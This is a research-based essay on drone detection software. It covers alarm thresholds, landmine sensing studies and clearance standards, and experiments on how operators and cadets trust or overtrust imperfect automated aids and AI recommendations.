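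A threshold also implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately. The original setting, with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. That threshold is best in the town if a miss is 58 times as bad as a false alarm, and in the village if a miss is only 1.4 times as bad. A unit that moves between the two without changing the setting has changed how much weight it gives to misses, probably without noticing.

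The formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but a squad that has taken cover for forty false alarms in one morning may ignore the next alarm. It also requires a likelihood ratio, so a raw confidence score can't be used in its place. The figures for firing are the least reliable in the table because they depend on the far end of the bell curve. A rate of 0.007% is 7 false alarms per 100,000 unarmed people, so checking it would take pictures of several hundred thousand people. Real detectors sometimes give very high scores to rocks and branches, which suggests that extreme errors are more common than a bell curve predicts.

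### Why more frames add so little

A drone films the same person many times a second, but the frames are not independent evidence. If they were, each alarm would multiply the odds of a weapon by 18. In the town, one alarm would raise the chance of a weapon from 1% to 15%, a second to 77% and a third to 98%. At 30 frames a second, the software would reach 98% in a tenth of a second.

The frames aren't independent, because most of what caused the first error is still there in the next frame. If a spade handle looks like a rifle at a certain angle, it will still look like one a thirtieth of a second later. A second alarm is therefore evidence that someone is armed only to the extent that, among people who have set off the first, armed people are more likely than unarmed people to set off another. Suppose 98% of the armed people and 90% of the unarmed ones do so. The multiplier is then 0.98 ÷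 0.90, or about 1.09, and the probability rises from 15.4% to 16.5%.

Some errors, such as those caused by electronic noise or momentary blur, change from frame to frame, and software can remove them by comparing frames. To catch the rest, a soldier needs another view that could go wrong for different reasons. He might get a view from another direction, use a different kind of sensor, wait until the person has turned round, or ask a colleague to look at the picture before seeing the label.

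Repeated all-clears add little assurance if the detector misses the same mines each time. If a detector missed a third of the mines in a field on each pass, and its misses were independent, three passes would leave about 4% of the mines unreported. But if it misses mines because grass covers them, the third pass will miss nearly all the mines that the first one did.

### Mines and other explosive hazards

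With mines, a miss can do much more harm than a false alarm. A patrol can walk round a suspicious stone or wait while an engineer looks at it, but a missed mine may kill someone or take their leg, possibly a farmer who arrives years after the soldiers have left. According to *Landmine Monitor 2025*, mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,279 people in 2024, and civilians made up 90% of the casualties whose status was known.

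The formula therefore gives a very low threshold. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and 1% of the places scanned hold a mine, the system should report anything with a likelihood ratio above about 0.1, including objects that look much more like stones than mines.

A low threshold helps only if the mine changes the picture. If soil covers a mine completely and leaves no mark that the camera can record, the picture is the same with or without the mine, and the likelihood ratio is 1. An all-clear then doesn't change the chance that a mine is buried there, however good the software is and however many times the drone goes back.

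### What drones find on the surface and underground

The broadest comparison of sensors is *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (Baur et al., 2026), which analysed 34 datasets collected with nine kinds of sensor at a test field in Pawnee, Oklahoma. The Demining Research Community, an American non-profit, has laid out about 150 inert mines, grenades, shells and other items there.

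| Method | Target | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera on a drone | Items on the surface | 94.8% |
| Ground-penetrating radar on a drone | Buried plastic items | 18.2% |
| Ground-penetrating radar on a cart | Buried plastic items | 55.6% |
| Handheld metal detectors and magnetometers | Buried items containing iron or steel | Over 95% |
| Handheld metal detectors and magnetometers | Buried plastic items | Under 10% |

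An ordinary colour camera did very well at finding items on the surface. Most modern mines are largely plastic, but the drone's radar found fewer than one in five of the buried plastic items, even though the drone flew only half a metre above the ground.

The 94.8% comes from people reading pictures, and it measures whether an item was recognisable more than whether anyone would have found it. In Baur and Nitsche's earlier study of the same field, which describes the method, an analyst went to each item's known position in the picture and judged how clearly it showed. In colour pictures taken from 12 m, the analyst could identify 369 of 382 views of surface items (96.6%) by their shape, size or features. The figure was 65 of 247 (26.3%) in thermal pictures and 51 of 120 (42.5%) in multispectral pictures, which record a few separate bands of visible and near-infrared light. The study left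 out items that soil or plants covered completely. Someone searching an unfamiliar field wouldn't know where to look and would have to find the covered items too.

Even a clear view may not be enough to identify an object. The analyst judged fewer than half of the items in the colour pictures to be unmistakable. The PMN-1, a common anti-personnel mine, is a short black cylinder that looks like an ice-hockey puck from above.

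Thermal cameras rely on a mine warming and cooling at a different rate from the soil, so they work best when the temperature is changing quickly, shortly after sunrise or before sunset. Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025), in *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, tested whether software detects mines better when thermal and colour pictures are mixed. They filmed 21 inert mines on the ground in Kansas in January and May, and trained several versions of YOLO on the footage. The best mixtures were 10% to 30% thermal, which fits the finding from Oklahoma that colour pictures carry most of the useful detail.

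The size of the mine mattered more than the choice of software. Average precision, which isn't the share of mines found, was 61.9% for anti-tank mines and 19.2% for anti-personnel mines, which are much smaller. Between heights of 5 m and 20 m, it fell from 65.1% to 25.4% for all types together and from 44.7% to 7.1% for plastic anti-personnel mines. Part of the fall was due to the cameras' resolution, so a sharper camera could be flown higher. The thermal camera's picture was 336 pixels wide, so at 20 m each pixel covered about 5 cm and a mine 10 cm across was two pixels wide.

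Gallagher and colleagues ran 27 trained models on 120 scenes, each in 11 mixtures of colour and thermal imagery, for a total of 35,640 evaluations. All the scenes show the same 21 mines at the same site as the training pictures, so the number of evaluations gives little assurance that the models would detect other mines in other soil.

Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, tested how well mine-detection software works outside the country where its training pictures were taken. Their collection has 33,771 colour pictures, taken from low-flying drones and ground vehicles, with harmless copies of two small anti-personnel mines, the PFM-1 and the PMA-2. They trained 35 versions of the software on pictures from Italy, then tested them on other Italian pictures and on pictures from the United States. Every version did worse on the American pictures. The best version found 81%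 of the visible mines in Italy and 68% in the United States. The YOLO models found 78% to 85% in Italy and 19% to 43% in the United States.

Many of the detectors missed more mines in the new country instead of raising more false alarms. One large model was right in 98% of its detections on the American pictures but found only 36% of the mines. A soldier who checked its alarms would find nearly all of them correct and might come to trust the software, although the lack of an alarm was almost no evidence that the ground was clear. In the example pictures, the software missed mines that were among plants, in shadow or partly covered.

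Vegetation may be the biggest practical obstacle to finding landmines by drone. Baur's *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection* (2025) presents a model that uses the height and density of vegetation to estimate what share of surface mines a detector will find. A survey team could use these estimates to schedule flights for the season when the ground is barest, and to mark the places where detecting no mines is weak evidence that there are none.

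### What clearance standards require

Humanitarian deminers have a formal procedure for deciding when people may enter suspect land. The international standard, *Land Release* (United Nations Mine Action Service, 2009, amended 2019), describes three ways to release land. A non-technical survey collects records and testimony without using instruments on the ground, and can cancel the suspicion. A technical survey investigates the ground and can reduce the suspect area. Clearance removes or destroys every explosive hazard in a given area down to a given depth. For all three, the standard requires the same level of confidence that the land is safe.

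Under the UNMAS standard, a search that found no evidence counts towards that level only if it "could reasonably have been expected to find evidence" had there been any. This is a requirement about the hit rate, though it gives no number. An all-clear is credible only if the method would very probably have raised an alarm over a mine in those conditions. A colour camera might meet the test for large mines on the surface of bare ground, but it plainly doesn't over long grass or for anything buried.

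Each country sets the detailed rules. *Technical Note 07.11/03*, a companion to the standard, advises countries to set a minimum depth for clearance and a minimum size of object that deminers must find. Cambodia's mine action authority, CMAA, accepts land as cleared only when the demining organisation has dealt with all mines and other explosive remnants to the agreed depth and has completed and recorded its quality checks. In Lebanon, LMAC's *Clearance Requirements* (2023) also requires an inspection of the cleared land before its owners get it back.

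The best result abroad in Lekhak and colleagues' test, finding 68% of the visible mines of two types, is far from that. In a 2011 publication, the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) cites a study of 15 clearance programmes, which found that only 2% of 292 square kilometres of cleared land had contained mines or other explosive remnants. As a rough calculation, if 2% of the plots in a field hold a mine, all of them on the surface, and a drone reports 68% of those plots with few false alarms, about 0.65% of the plots with no alarm still hold a mine. That is about a third of the original risk per plot, but a farmer who works 100 of these plots has a nearly one in two chance of working at least one that is mined.

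The 2% figure also means that deminers spent most of their effort on land that held nothing. A drone that finds mines on the surface can help by showing them where to start. The UNMAS standard counts the sight of explosive parts or craters as direct evidence, which turns a suspected area into a confirmed one. A drone's alarm, once a person verifies it, can therefore help add land to the list of dangerous areas, but the drone's all-clear can't remove land from it. Lekhak and colleagues likewise write that remote sensing supports survey but doesn't replace clearance.

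Soldiers under fire can't wait for mines to be cleared. If a platoon has to cross one of two fields tonight, and a survey that would reveal two thirds of the surface mines found mines in only one, the platoon has good reason to cross the other. It still has to treat that field as mined and watch where it steps. It also needs to know when the drone flew, because a field that was free of mines in the morning may be mined by evening. Gallagher and colleagues note that drones in Ukraine now lay mines as well as look for them.

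## How operators respond to alarms and to silence

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm or an all-clear is right. The operator still has to decide how to respond, usually while busy with something else. The operator can act on an alarm, check it first or ignore it. When there is no alarm, the operator can get on with other work or keep watching the video in case the software has missed something.

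### Compliance and reliance on silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that trusting an alarm and trusting silence are separate kinds of trust. He developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting as the machine advises when it raises an alarm, as when a squad leader orders everyone down. Reliance on silence, which researchers often call "reliance", is taking the absence of an alarm to mean that there is no threat, as when a squad leader stops watching the video because no alarm has sounded.

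The distinction implies that false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they give operators a reason to doubt alarms but not silence. Misses should reduce only reliance on silence, since they don't give operators a reason to doubt the alarms that do sound. An operator who complies less responds to alarms late or not at all, while one who relies less on silence keeps checking the raw video or gauges and does other jobs worse.

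Researchers call the loss of compliance the "cry wolf" effect. Some loss of compliance is sensible, because an alarm that is true 15% of the time, as in the market town, deserves a more cautious response than one that is true 89% of the time. The effect does harm when it delays or prevents the response to a real threat. People also don't always adjust enough. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students used a warning indicator to help them look for a signal, and they kept responding to invalid warnings until the end.

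### Pilots in a drone simulator

Psychologists at the University of Illinois tested the prediction in a series of experiments, several funded by the US Army. In one that Dixon and Wickens published in 2006, participants flew a simulated drone between waypoints, searched the ground for targets and watched four gauges for system failures. An aid sounded an alarm when it classified a gauge reading as a failure. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports that, in that experiment, more misses weakened only reliance on silence, while more false alarms seemed to weaken both responses. The evidence for the second effect was thin because the experiment measured performance on the other tasks too coarsely.

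*Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), compared participants in that experiment who had an aid with those who had none. Participants with aids that were right 64% of the time did worse than those without in all four comparisons, and two of the differences were statistically significant. Participants with an aid that was right 80% of the time did about as well as those without one.

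Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used an eye tracker to study the attention of 39 student pilots in four groups. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and the other two each had an aid described as 60% reliable. One of these unreliable aids gave three false alarms and missed one of the ten failures, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

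| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the gauges, quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Gaze on the camera picture, quiet periods | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to report a failure, busy periods | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

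(The delay runs from the alarm or, for pilots without an aid, from the failure.)

Much of the pilots' behavior fits Meyer's prediction. Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid, and spent less time on the camera picture. But when an alarm sounded, they looked within 4 seconds. Pilots whose aid mostly gave false alarms took 16 seconds to look. Wickens and colleagues estimate that these pilots then checked the gauges for about 7.5 seconds longer than pilots with a perfect aid before responding.

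The first unreliable aid flagged nine of ten failures and the second only seven, yet busy pilots detected fewer failures with the first. In quiet periods, every group detected all of them. Lowering the alarm threshold to catch more threats may therefore lead operators to catch fewer, at least when they are overloaded. The percentages are based on small numbers, since each pilot met only ten failures, some of them in quiet periods.

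### The experiment with 32 students

Dixon and colleagues designed their next experiment to measure more precisely how false alarms affect operators' response to silence. Thirty-two students each used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while watching a single gauge, which was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out the gauge's value and press a key if it went outside a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800.

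After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them. A quarter of the students had no aid. The others heard a synthetic voice when the aid detected a failure. The perfect aid announced all 40 failures and nothing else. The aid prone to false alarms announced all 40 but also gave 32 false alarms. The aid prone to misses announced 8 failures, missed 32 and gave no false alarms.

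Both imperfect aids were right in 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. With the first, 56% of alarms were true and silence was always right. With the second, alarms were always true and silence was right 56% of the time. The researchers told the students in advance how their aid would err, so a student who reasoned from this would have checked the gauge at every alarm from the first aid and ignored it the rest of the time.

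| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Agreement with true alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with false alarms | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreement with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement with misses | – | – | – | 5% |

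Here d′ measures how well students, with the help of an aid if they had one, told failures from normal readings. Students with the aid prone to false alarms did significantly worse than those with no aid. Students with the aid prone to misses also scored lower than those with no aid, but that difference could be due to chance.

Misses did not reduce compliance. When the aid that missed failures raised an alarm, students responded in 0.37 seconds, as fast as with the perfect aid. They had also kept reading the gauge, which is how they caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed. False alarms reduced compliance. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, four times as long as with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted about 11 of the 32 false alarms, so they had not become good at telling which alarms were false.

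In the joystick task, Dixon and colleagues measured tracking errors only in the seconds before a failure or an alarm, when students whose aid was prone to false alarms had no need to look at the gauge. The average error was 243 in that group and 182 in the group whose aid was prone to misses, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other two groups it was roughly 100 to 130. The false-alarm group also tracked clearly worse than the perfect-aid group in trials where the aid stayed silent and nothing failed. These students were apparently watching the gauge while the aid was silent, which was surprising because their aid never missed a failure.

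### Why false alarms harmed both responses

Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations, the first being that the alarm sound is distracting. Their false-alarm group heard it in 72 of 80 trials. But the tracking errors came before the alarm in each trial, so the distraction would have had to last from one trial to the next.

Their second explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. A student who checks the gauge after a false alarm sees at once that the aid was wrong, and may conclude that it is unreliable in general, in its silences as well as its alarms. Wickens and colleagues had suspected the same when they saw that pilots who got false alarms looked at the gauges twice as much as those with a perfect aid.

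Finally, students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because looking early should have made responses faster, and they were slower. But looking early makes sense when alarms come in nine trials out of ten, and students might still have needed to look again after the alarm sounded. If this was the reason, false alarms should reduce reliance on silence less where alarms are rare.

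Results from other experiments conflict on this second kind of damage. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), student pilots did a tracking task while an aid warned them of approaching aircraft. When the researchers changed the balance from equal numbers of false alarms and misses to four false alarms for each miss, compliance fell but tracking improved. Colcombe's dissertation, on similar alarms, found instead that more false alarms led to worse tracking and poorer working memory. A lower alarm threshold gives the operator less reason to watch for misses, but it also means more alarms interrupt the other task. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task and on how long each alarm takes to check.

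The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is stronger. In *On the relation between reliance and compliance in an aided visual scanning*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) also found that compliance was fairly stable and unaffected by irrelevant information, which fits the finding that misses do not affect it.

### From gauges to threats

Most of these aids monitored gauges, and none of the experiments described so far tested an aid that looked for threats. An operator can find the correct reading on a gauge by looking, even if the gauge is hard to read. An operator who checks an alarm on drone video may find a rifle two pixels wide and still not know whether the alarm is true. Checking video takes longer and is less conclusive, so false alarms could do more damage than they did in Illinois.

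Misses could also weaken soldiers' reliance on silence less than they weakened students', because patrols rarely find out about them. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show students whether they had been right. A detector that errs mostly by missing threats, like the large model in Lekhak and colleagues' test, would therefore give soldiers no visible reason to stop relying on its silence.

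Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, studied an aid that searched for military targets alongside the operator of a simulated drone. Dixon and colleagues, citing an earlier report by the same three researchers, say that false alarms disrupted the operator's other work at least as much as misses did.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives reasons not to generalise too quickly from earlier experiments, most of which used difficult detection tasks. When people can see every object and every mistake for themselves, false alarms may not be worse than misses. A 2006 comparison of easy misses with easy false alarms found similar effects on trust. People may also mind misses more when a miss could kill someone. The paper cites a 2025 experiment in which an object detector's mistakes reduced people's performance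 but not their trust in it. An army's survey of its drone operators could therefore show unchanged trust while their performance gets worse.

### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments to estimate how often an aid must be right before it helps. They put the threshold at about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. With aids less reliable than that, people tended to do worse than with no aid. Designers and researchers have used the figure as a rule of thumb ever since, although the evidence for it is weak.

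Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies and a finer measure of how much each aid helped or harmed. Their best estimate of the crossing point was 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies showed any harm, both from the Illinois group's work with gauges, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

In all the studies where people had only one task, the aid helped on average. In a simulated combat identification task, students did better with an aid that was right 88% of the time. In an artificial visual search, an aid helped even though only 23% of its alarms were true. So imperfect aids seem most likely to do harm when the operator is also flying, navigating or talking on the radio, as a squad leader with a drone usually is.

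A deeper problem is that any such percentage depends on how many harmless cases one counts, as with the broken detector in the market town. Rein and colleagues found this with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software passed the 65% mark when they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly not flagged, and failed when they counted none of them. A drone that scans thousands of unarmed people would pass easily, however unreliable its alarms were.

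People also underuse good aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid with a d′ of 3, about as good as the detector in the market-town example, gave participants a judgement and an estimate of its certainty. Participants used it so little that they performed close to the least efficient of the models the researchers compared them with, and they combined their judgement with the aid's less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. Wickens and Colcombe describe the opposite error, in which people keep relying on an aid so poor that they would do better to ignore it. A unit can't assume it knows whether its soldiers will trust a drone too much or too little.

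### Marks that draw the eye

An alarm on a drone's video is usually a box or symbol in the picture, so it also shows the operator where to look. In a visual-search experiment with headsets that overlay symbols on the scene, arrows and small maps showing a target's location helped people more than a picture of what to look for. In the rare cases when the cue was wrong, the most effective kind hurt performance the most, because people more often followed it without examining the images.

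The same habit probably makes operators miss targets that the software has not marked. If an operator looks at the box around one gunman and moves on, he won't check the edge of the picture, where the software may have missed a second gunman. The headset experiment supports this inference only indirectly, because it tested wrong cues and not this case. But the Illinois pilots' gaze shares show that looking longer at one place leaves less time for others.

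People may find it hard to ignore marks in the picture even when they know the marks are unreliable. Students in Meyer's study found it particularly difficult to ignore invalid warnings that were part of the display they were judging, and a box drawn on the video is this kind of warning. A sound or a light beside the screen would be easier to ignore but would not show where the object is.

### Long shifts and several drones

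Surveillance can go on for hours with little happening, and vigilance, the ability to keep attending to rare events, tends to decline. At the University of Central Florida, 131 students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, software marked some of the tanks in still pictures as enemies, and the students had 20 seconds to authorise or refuse a strike on them. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in their dimensions and gun length. The software's recommendations were right 60% of the time for one group and 87% for the other.

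With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task stayed steady for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when the students could see that the session was almost over. Accuracy declined less in the group with better software. The students also left more pictures unprocessed after the first 45 minutes. In laboratory tests of vigilance, most of the decline usually occurs within half an hour, so having several tasks may have kept the students alert for longer.

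On the tank task, students accepted fewer of the software's recommendations as time went on, especially when the software was unreliable. The researchers had expected tired students to accept more of them to save effort. At first the students agreed with the software more often than its accuracy justified, but by the end they agreed less often than it justified. A commander who worries only that tired operators will approve anything the software recommends could therefore overlook the risk that they will reject good recommendations. The students had an hour's training, and no one's life depended on their decisions.

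New systems give one operator more to supervise. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) presents software that turns a one-sentence request into routes for up to five drones, then searches their pictures for an incident. It locates the incident in most missions but can still leave the operator with dozens of frames to inspect. The developers suggest ranking reports by score, grouping neighbouring frames into one report and letting the operator adjust the alarm threshold. Grouping looks promising because an operator could dismiss a spade that resembles a rifle in 30 frames with one check instead of 30. The developers tested the system without human participants and present their claims about operators as hypotheses.

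### A test with military operators

Almost all the participants in the studies so far were students. For *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) recruited 22 US Army operators of the Gray Eagle and Shadow drones, who averaged about six years' experience. Each spent an hour in the Army's own simulator, using the camera of a Gray Eagle circling at 10,000 feet. Their main task was to find a particular person in a busy civilian area. They also had to confirm or reject each report of an armoured personnel carrier from a new aid. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators. For the rest, it was 70% accurate and gave three times as many false alarms.

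The difference in reliability did not change operators' trust on either of the two main questionnaires. Wilson and colleagues had expected a large effect, about one standard deviation, but found less than a fifth of a standard deviation. They also recorded how operators used the aid, but the results they report are about what the operators said.

Reliability may still matter to experienced operators despite this result. The pandemic kept the researchers from recruiting the 34 people they had planned, and with 11 in each group, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference. The aid also served a secondary task, so its false alarms may have mattered little to someone busy looking for a person. The groups did differ on two individual questions. Operators with the more reliable aid rated it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when unsure. Such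 differences sometimes arise by chance when a study asks many questions, but both were in the expected direction.

Fatigue may have influenced the results. The operators came to the simulator in the evening, after more than 12 hours on duty. Trust in the two aids differed by 5.0 points among those who felt most tired, 1.4 in the middle group and 0.4 among the least tired. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people treat monitoring an aid as an extra task and stop doing it if the aid is unreliable, which would also explain why the Florida students accepted fewer recommendations. But the analysis divides 22 people into six groups of fewer than four on average, so one or two unusual operators could have produced the pattern.

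## What people do when the machine disagrees with them

In most of those simulators, the aid drew the operator's attention to something and the operator then looked. The choice is harder when the operator has already reached a conclusion and the software contradicts it. For example, an operator may decide that a man is a farmer, then see the software label him "armed person". She must then change her mind or overrule the machine. Three experiments put people in this position with a military task, and the researchers who ran them disagree about whether people trust such advice too much.

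### A simulated drone strike

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked civilians to fly a simulated armed drone over 12 sites and kill enemies without harming allied civilians. At each site, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings appeared one after another for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. The task tested memory for a symbol under pressure, not the ability to recognise a fighter or a weapon.

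To make the choice feel serious, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that enemies who escaped would kill civilians, so participants could not keep civilians safe by never firing.

Participants gave a first answer and rated their confidence in it, then heard a robot's view. The robot had introduced itself as a partner that could process such images but could make mistakes, and had said that the final decisions were theirs. It did not actually process the images, and it contradicted participants at half of the sites whether or not their answers were correct. Participants then answered again, learned whether the robot agreed with their new answer, and either launched a missile or withdrew.

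| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

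The drop in accuracy applies only to the half of the sites where the robot disagreed. Over all 12 sites, accuracy fell by roughly nine points in the first experiment and twelve in the second.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, some students sat beside a life-sized humanoid robot and others saw it projected on a wall, and both groups followed it equally often. The second experiment compared an animated humanoid, a talking machine with cameras, and the same machine giving its verdicts in a text box. Participants reversed their identifications in 67.9%, 68.9% and 65.1% of disagreements respectively. The text box, which is the most similar to a label on a drone operator's screen, was almost as persuasive as the humanoid.

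In the first experiment, students who gave way to the robot had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, while those who held out had rated theirs at 66. Giving way did not make students more confident, so many acted on the robot's answer while still doubting it. Students also gave way more often when their first answer was wrong. If their first answers were as accurate at the sites where the robot disagreed as elsewhere, the published averages imply that they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues report the same tendency in the second experiment, but its averages imply the opposite under that assumption, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

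Participants were also less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", so the robot's disagreement was more likely to change a decision to strike than a decision to hold fire. This is safer for the people being watched, but it might be more dangerous for a squad waiting for help against a real gunman.

### Whether following the robot was reasonable

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI when lives are at stake. Their participants relied on the robot too much, since they would have scored better by ignoring it. But they did not know that its answers were random, and following it may have been sensible given what they knew.

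When there are only two possible answers and two judges disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let p be the chance that the participant is right and q the chance that the robot is, and suppose that they err independently. Then

Probability that the robot is right after a disagreement = q × (1 − p) ÷ (q × (1 − p) + p × (1 − q))

After a disagreement, the robot is more likely than not to be right if its accuracy (q) is greater than the participant's (p), so the participant should follow whichever of the two is more accurate. Someone who thinks she has a 55% chance of being right and the robot has a 75% chance should conclude, after a disagreement, that there is a 71% chance the robot is right.

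Participants in the second experiment thought the robot was better at the task than they were. On a scale from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"), they rated its ability at 3.78 and their own at 2.85. Those who saw a larger gap in the robot's favour reversed more of their decisions. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had already deferred to it.

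Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty, because it had said it could make mistakes and then disagreed with them half the time. But a good robot would also have disagreed often on such a hard task. If a participant is right 72% of the time and a robot 75%, they will disagree at 39% of sites on average, or between four and five out of 12, and at six or more in almost a third of sessions. Participants had no other way to find out, because nobody told them after each site whether they had been right, and the photograph that stayed on the screen no longer showed the symbol they needed to check.

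Their mistake was to assume from the start that a machine presented as an image analyst would be good at analysing images. Soldiers given a drone with detection software are likely to make the same assumption unless someone measures how often the software is right and tells them.

### Nine thousand people and the aircraft test

Some people may be more inclined than others to assume that the machine is right. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) proposed that this depends on how much a person knows about AI. They predicted that people who know nothing about it would be wary, people who know a little would overrate it, and people who know a lot would judge it about right. The second prediction draws on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

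They tested the idea on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. They first practised on five clear pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to decide, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

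After each answer, most participants received advice and could change their minds. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and participants read that the adviser was either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. About one round in nine had no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the chance of a change rose and then fell as background in AI increased, as predicted. With other characteristics held at their averages, it was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Background combined three measures: how much people had heard about AI, how much they had used it or programmed, and how they did on two quiz questions. The curve was steepest for how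 much people had heard about AI, where the chance of a change went from 19% to 29%, then down to 22%.

This curve shows how often people changed their answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, although it is often read as a measure of automation bias. People at the top of the scale might have been better at spotting bad advice, or they might have ignored more advice of every kind. Among people who had done badly during practice, the changes they made after the algorithm's advice were right about half the time if they had little background in AI and nearly 70% of the time if they had a lot, which favours the first explanation for that group.

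The top of the curve is also based on few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, and three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale whose highest score was close to 0.9. The differences are modest too. An army that gave its least informed soldiers a short introduction to AI might make them a few percentage points more likely to follow a machine's advice. Whether that helped or did harm would depend on how good the machine was.

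People's skill at the task itself mattered about as much. When an algorithm advised them, people who had got every practice picture wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They thought the cadets might follow machines too readily, because armies value speed, or less readily, because West Point teaches its students about AI and its limits.

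The main analysis covers the algorithm's advice in the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to determine the answer. Cadets switched from a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone than the public to automation bias but just as prone to algorithm aversion, and that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups.

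After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, the researchers also report that the cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These figures are about twice the first pair, 3.9% and 9.0%, mainly because the denominators differ. The first pair appears to be a share of all the easier trials with the algorithm, including those where its advice was right. The second is a share of only the trials with wrong advice, which were about half of the total. Doubling the first pair gives 7.8% and 18.0%, so the adjustment itself changed little.

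Even the second pair understates how persuasive wrong advice was. If a participant has already chosen the wrong answer and the algorithm gives the same one, the advice does harm by confirming the error, but the participant has no right answer to abandon. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance (2026)*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, says more generally that one must know whether a person was right before the advice came. A rough correction is to assume that participants' first answers were as accurate as their answers in practice, which were right 77% of the time for the cadets and 52% for the public.

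| Followed the algorithm's wrong advice, as a share of | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with the algorithm | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials in which its advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which its advice was wrong and the first answer right (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The students in the first drone experiment abandoned 53% of their right answers, which is the comparable figure. Much of the gap between 3.9% in one study and 58.3% in the other therefore comes from counting different things, although a real difference remains.

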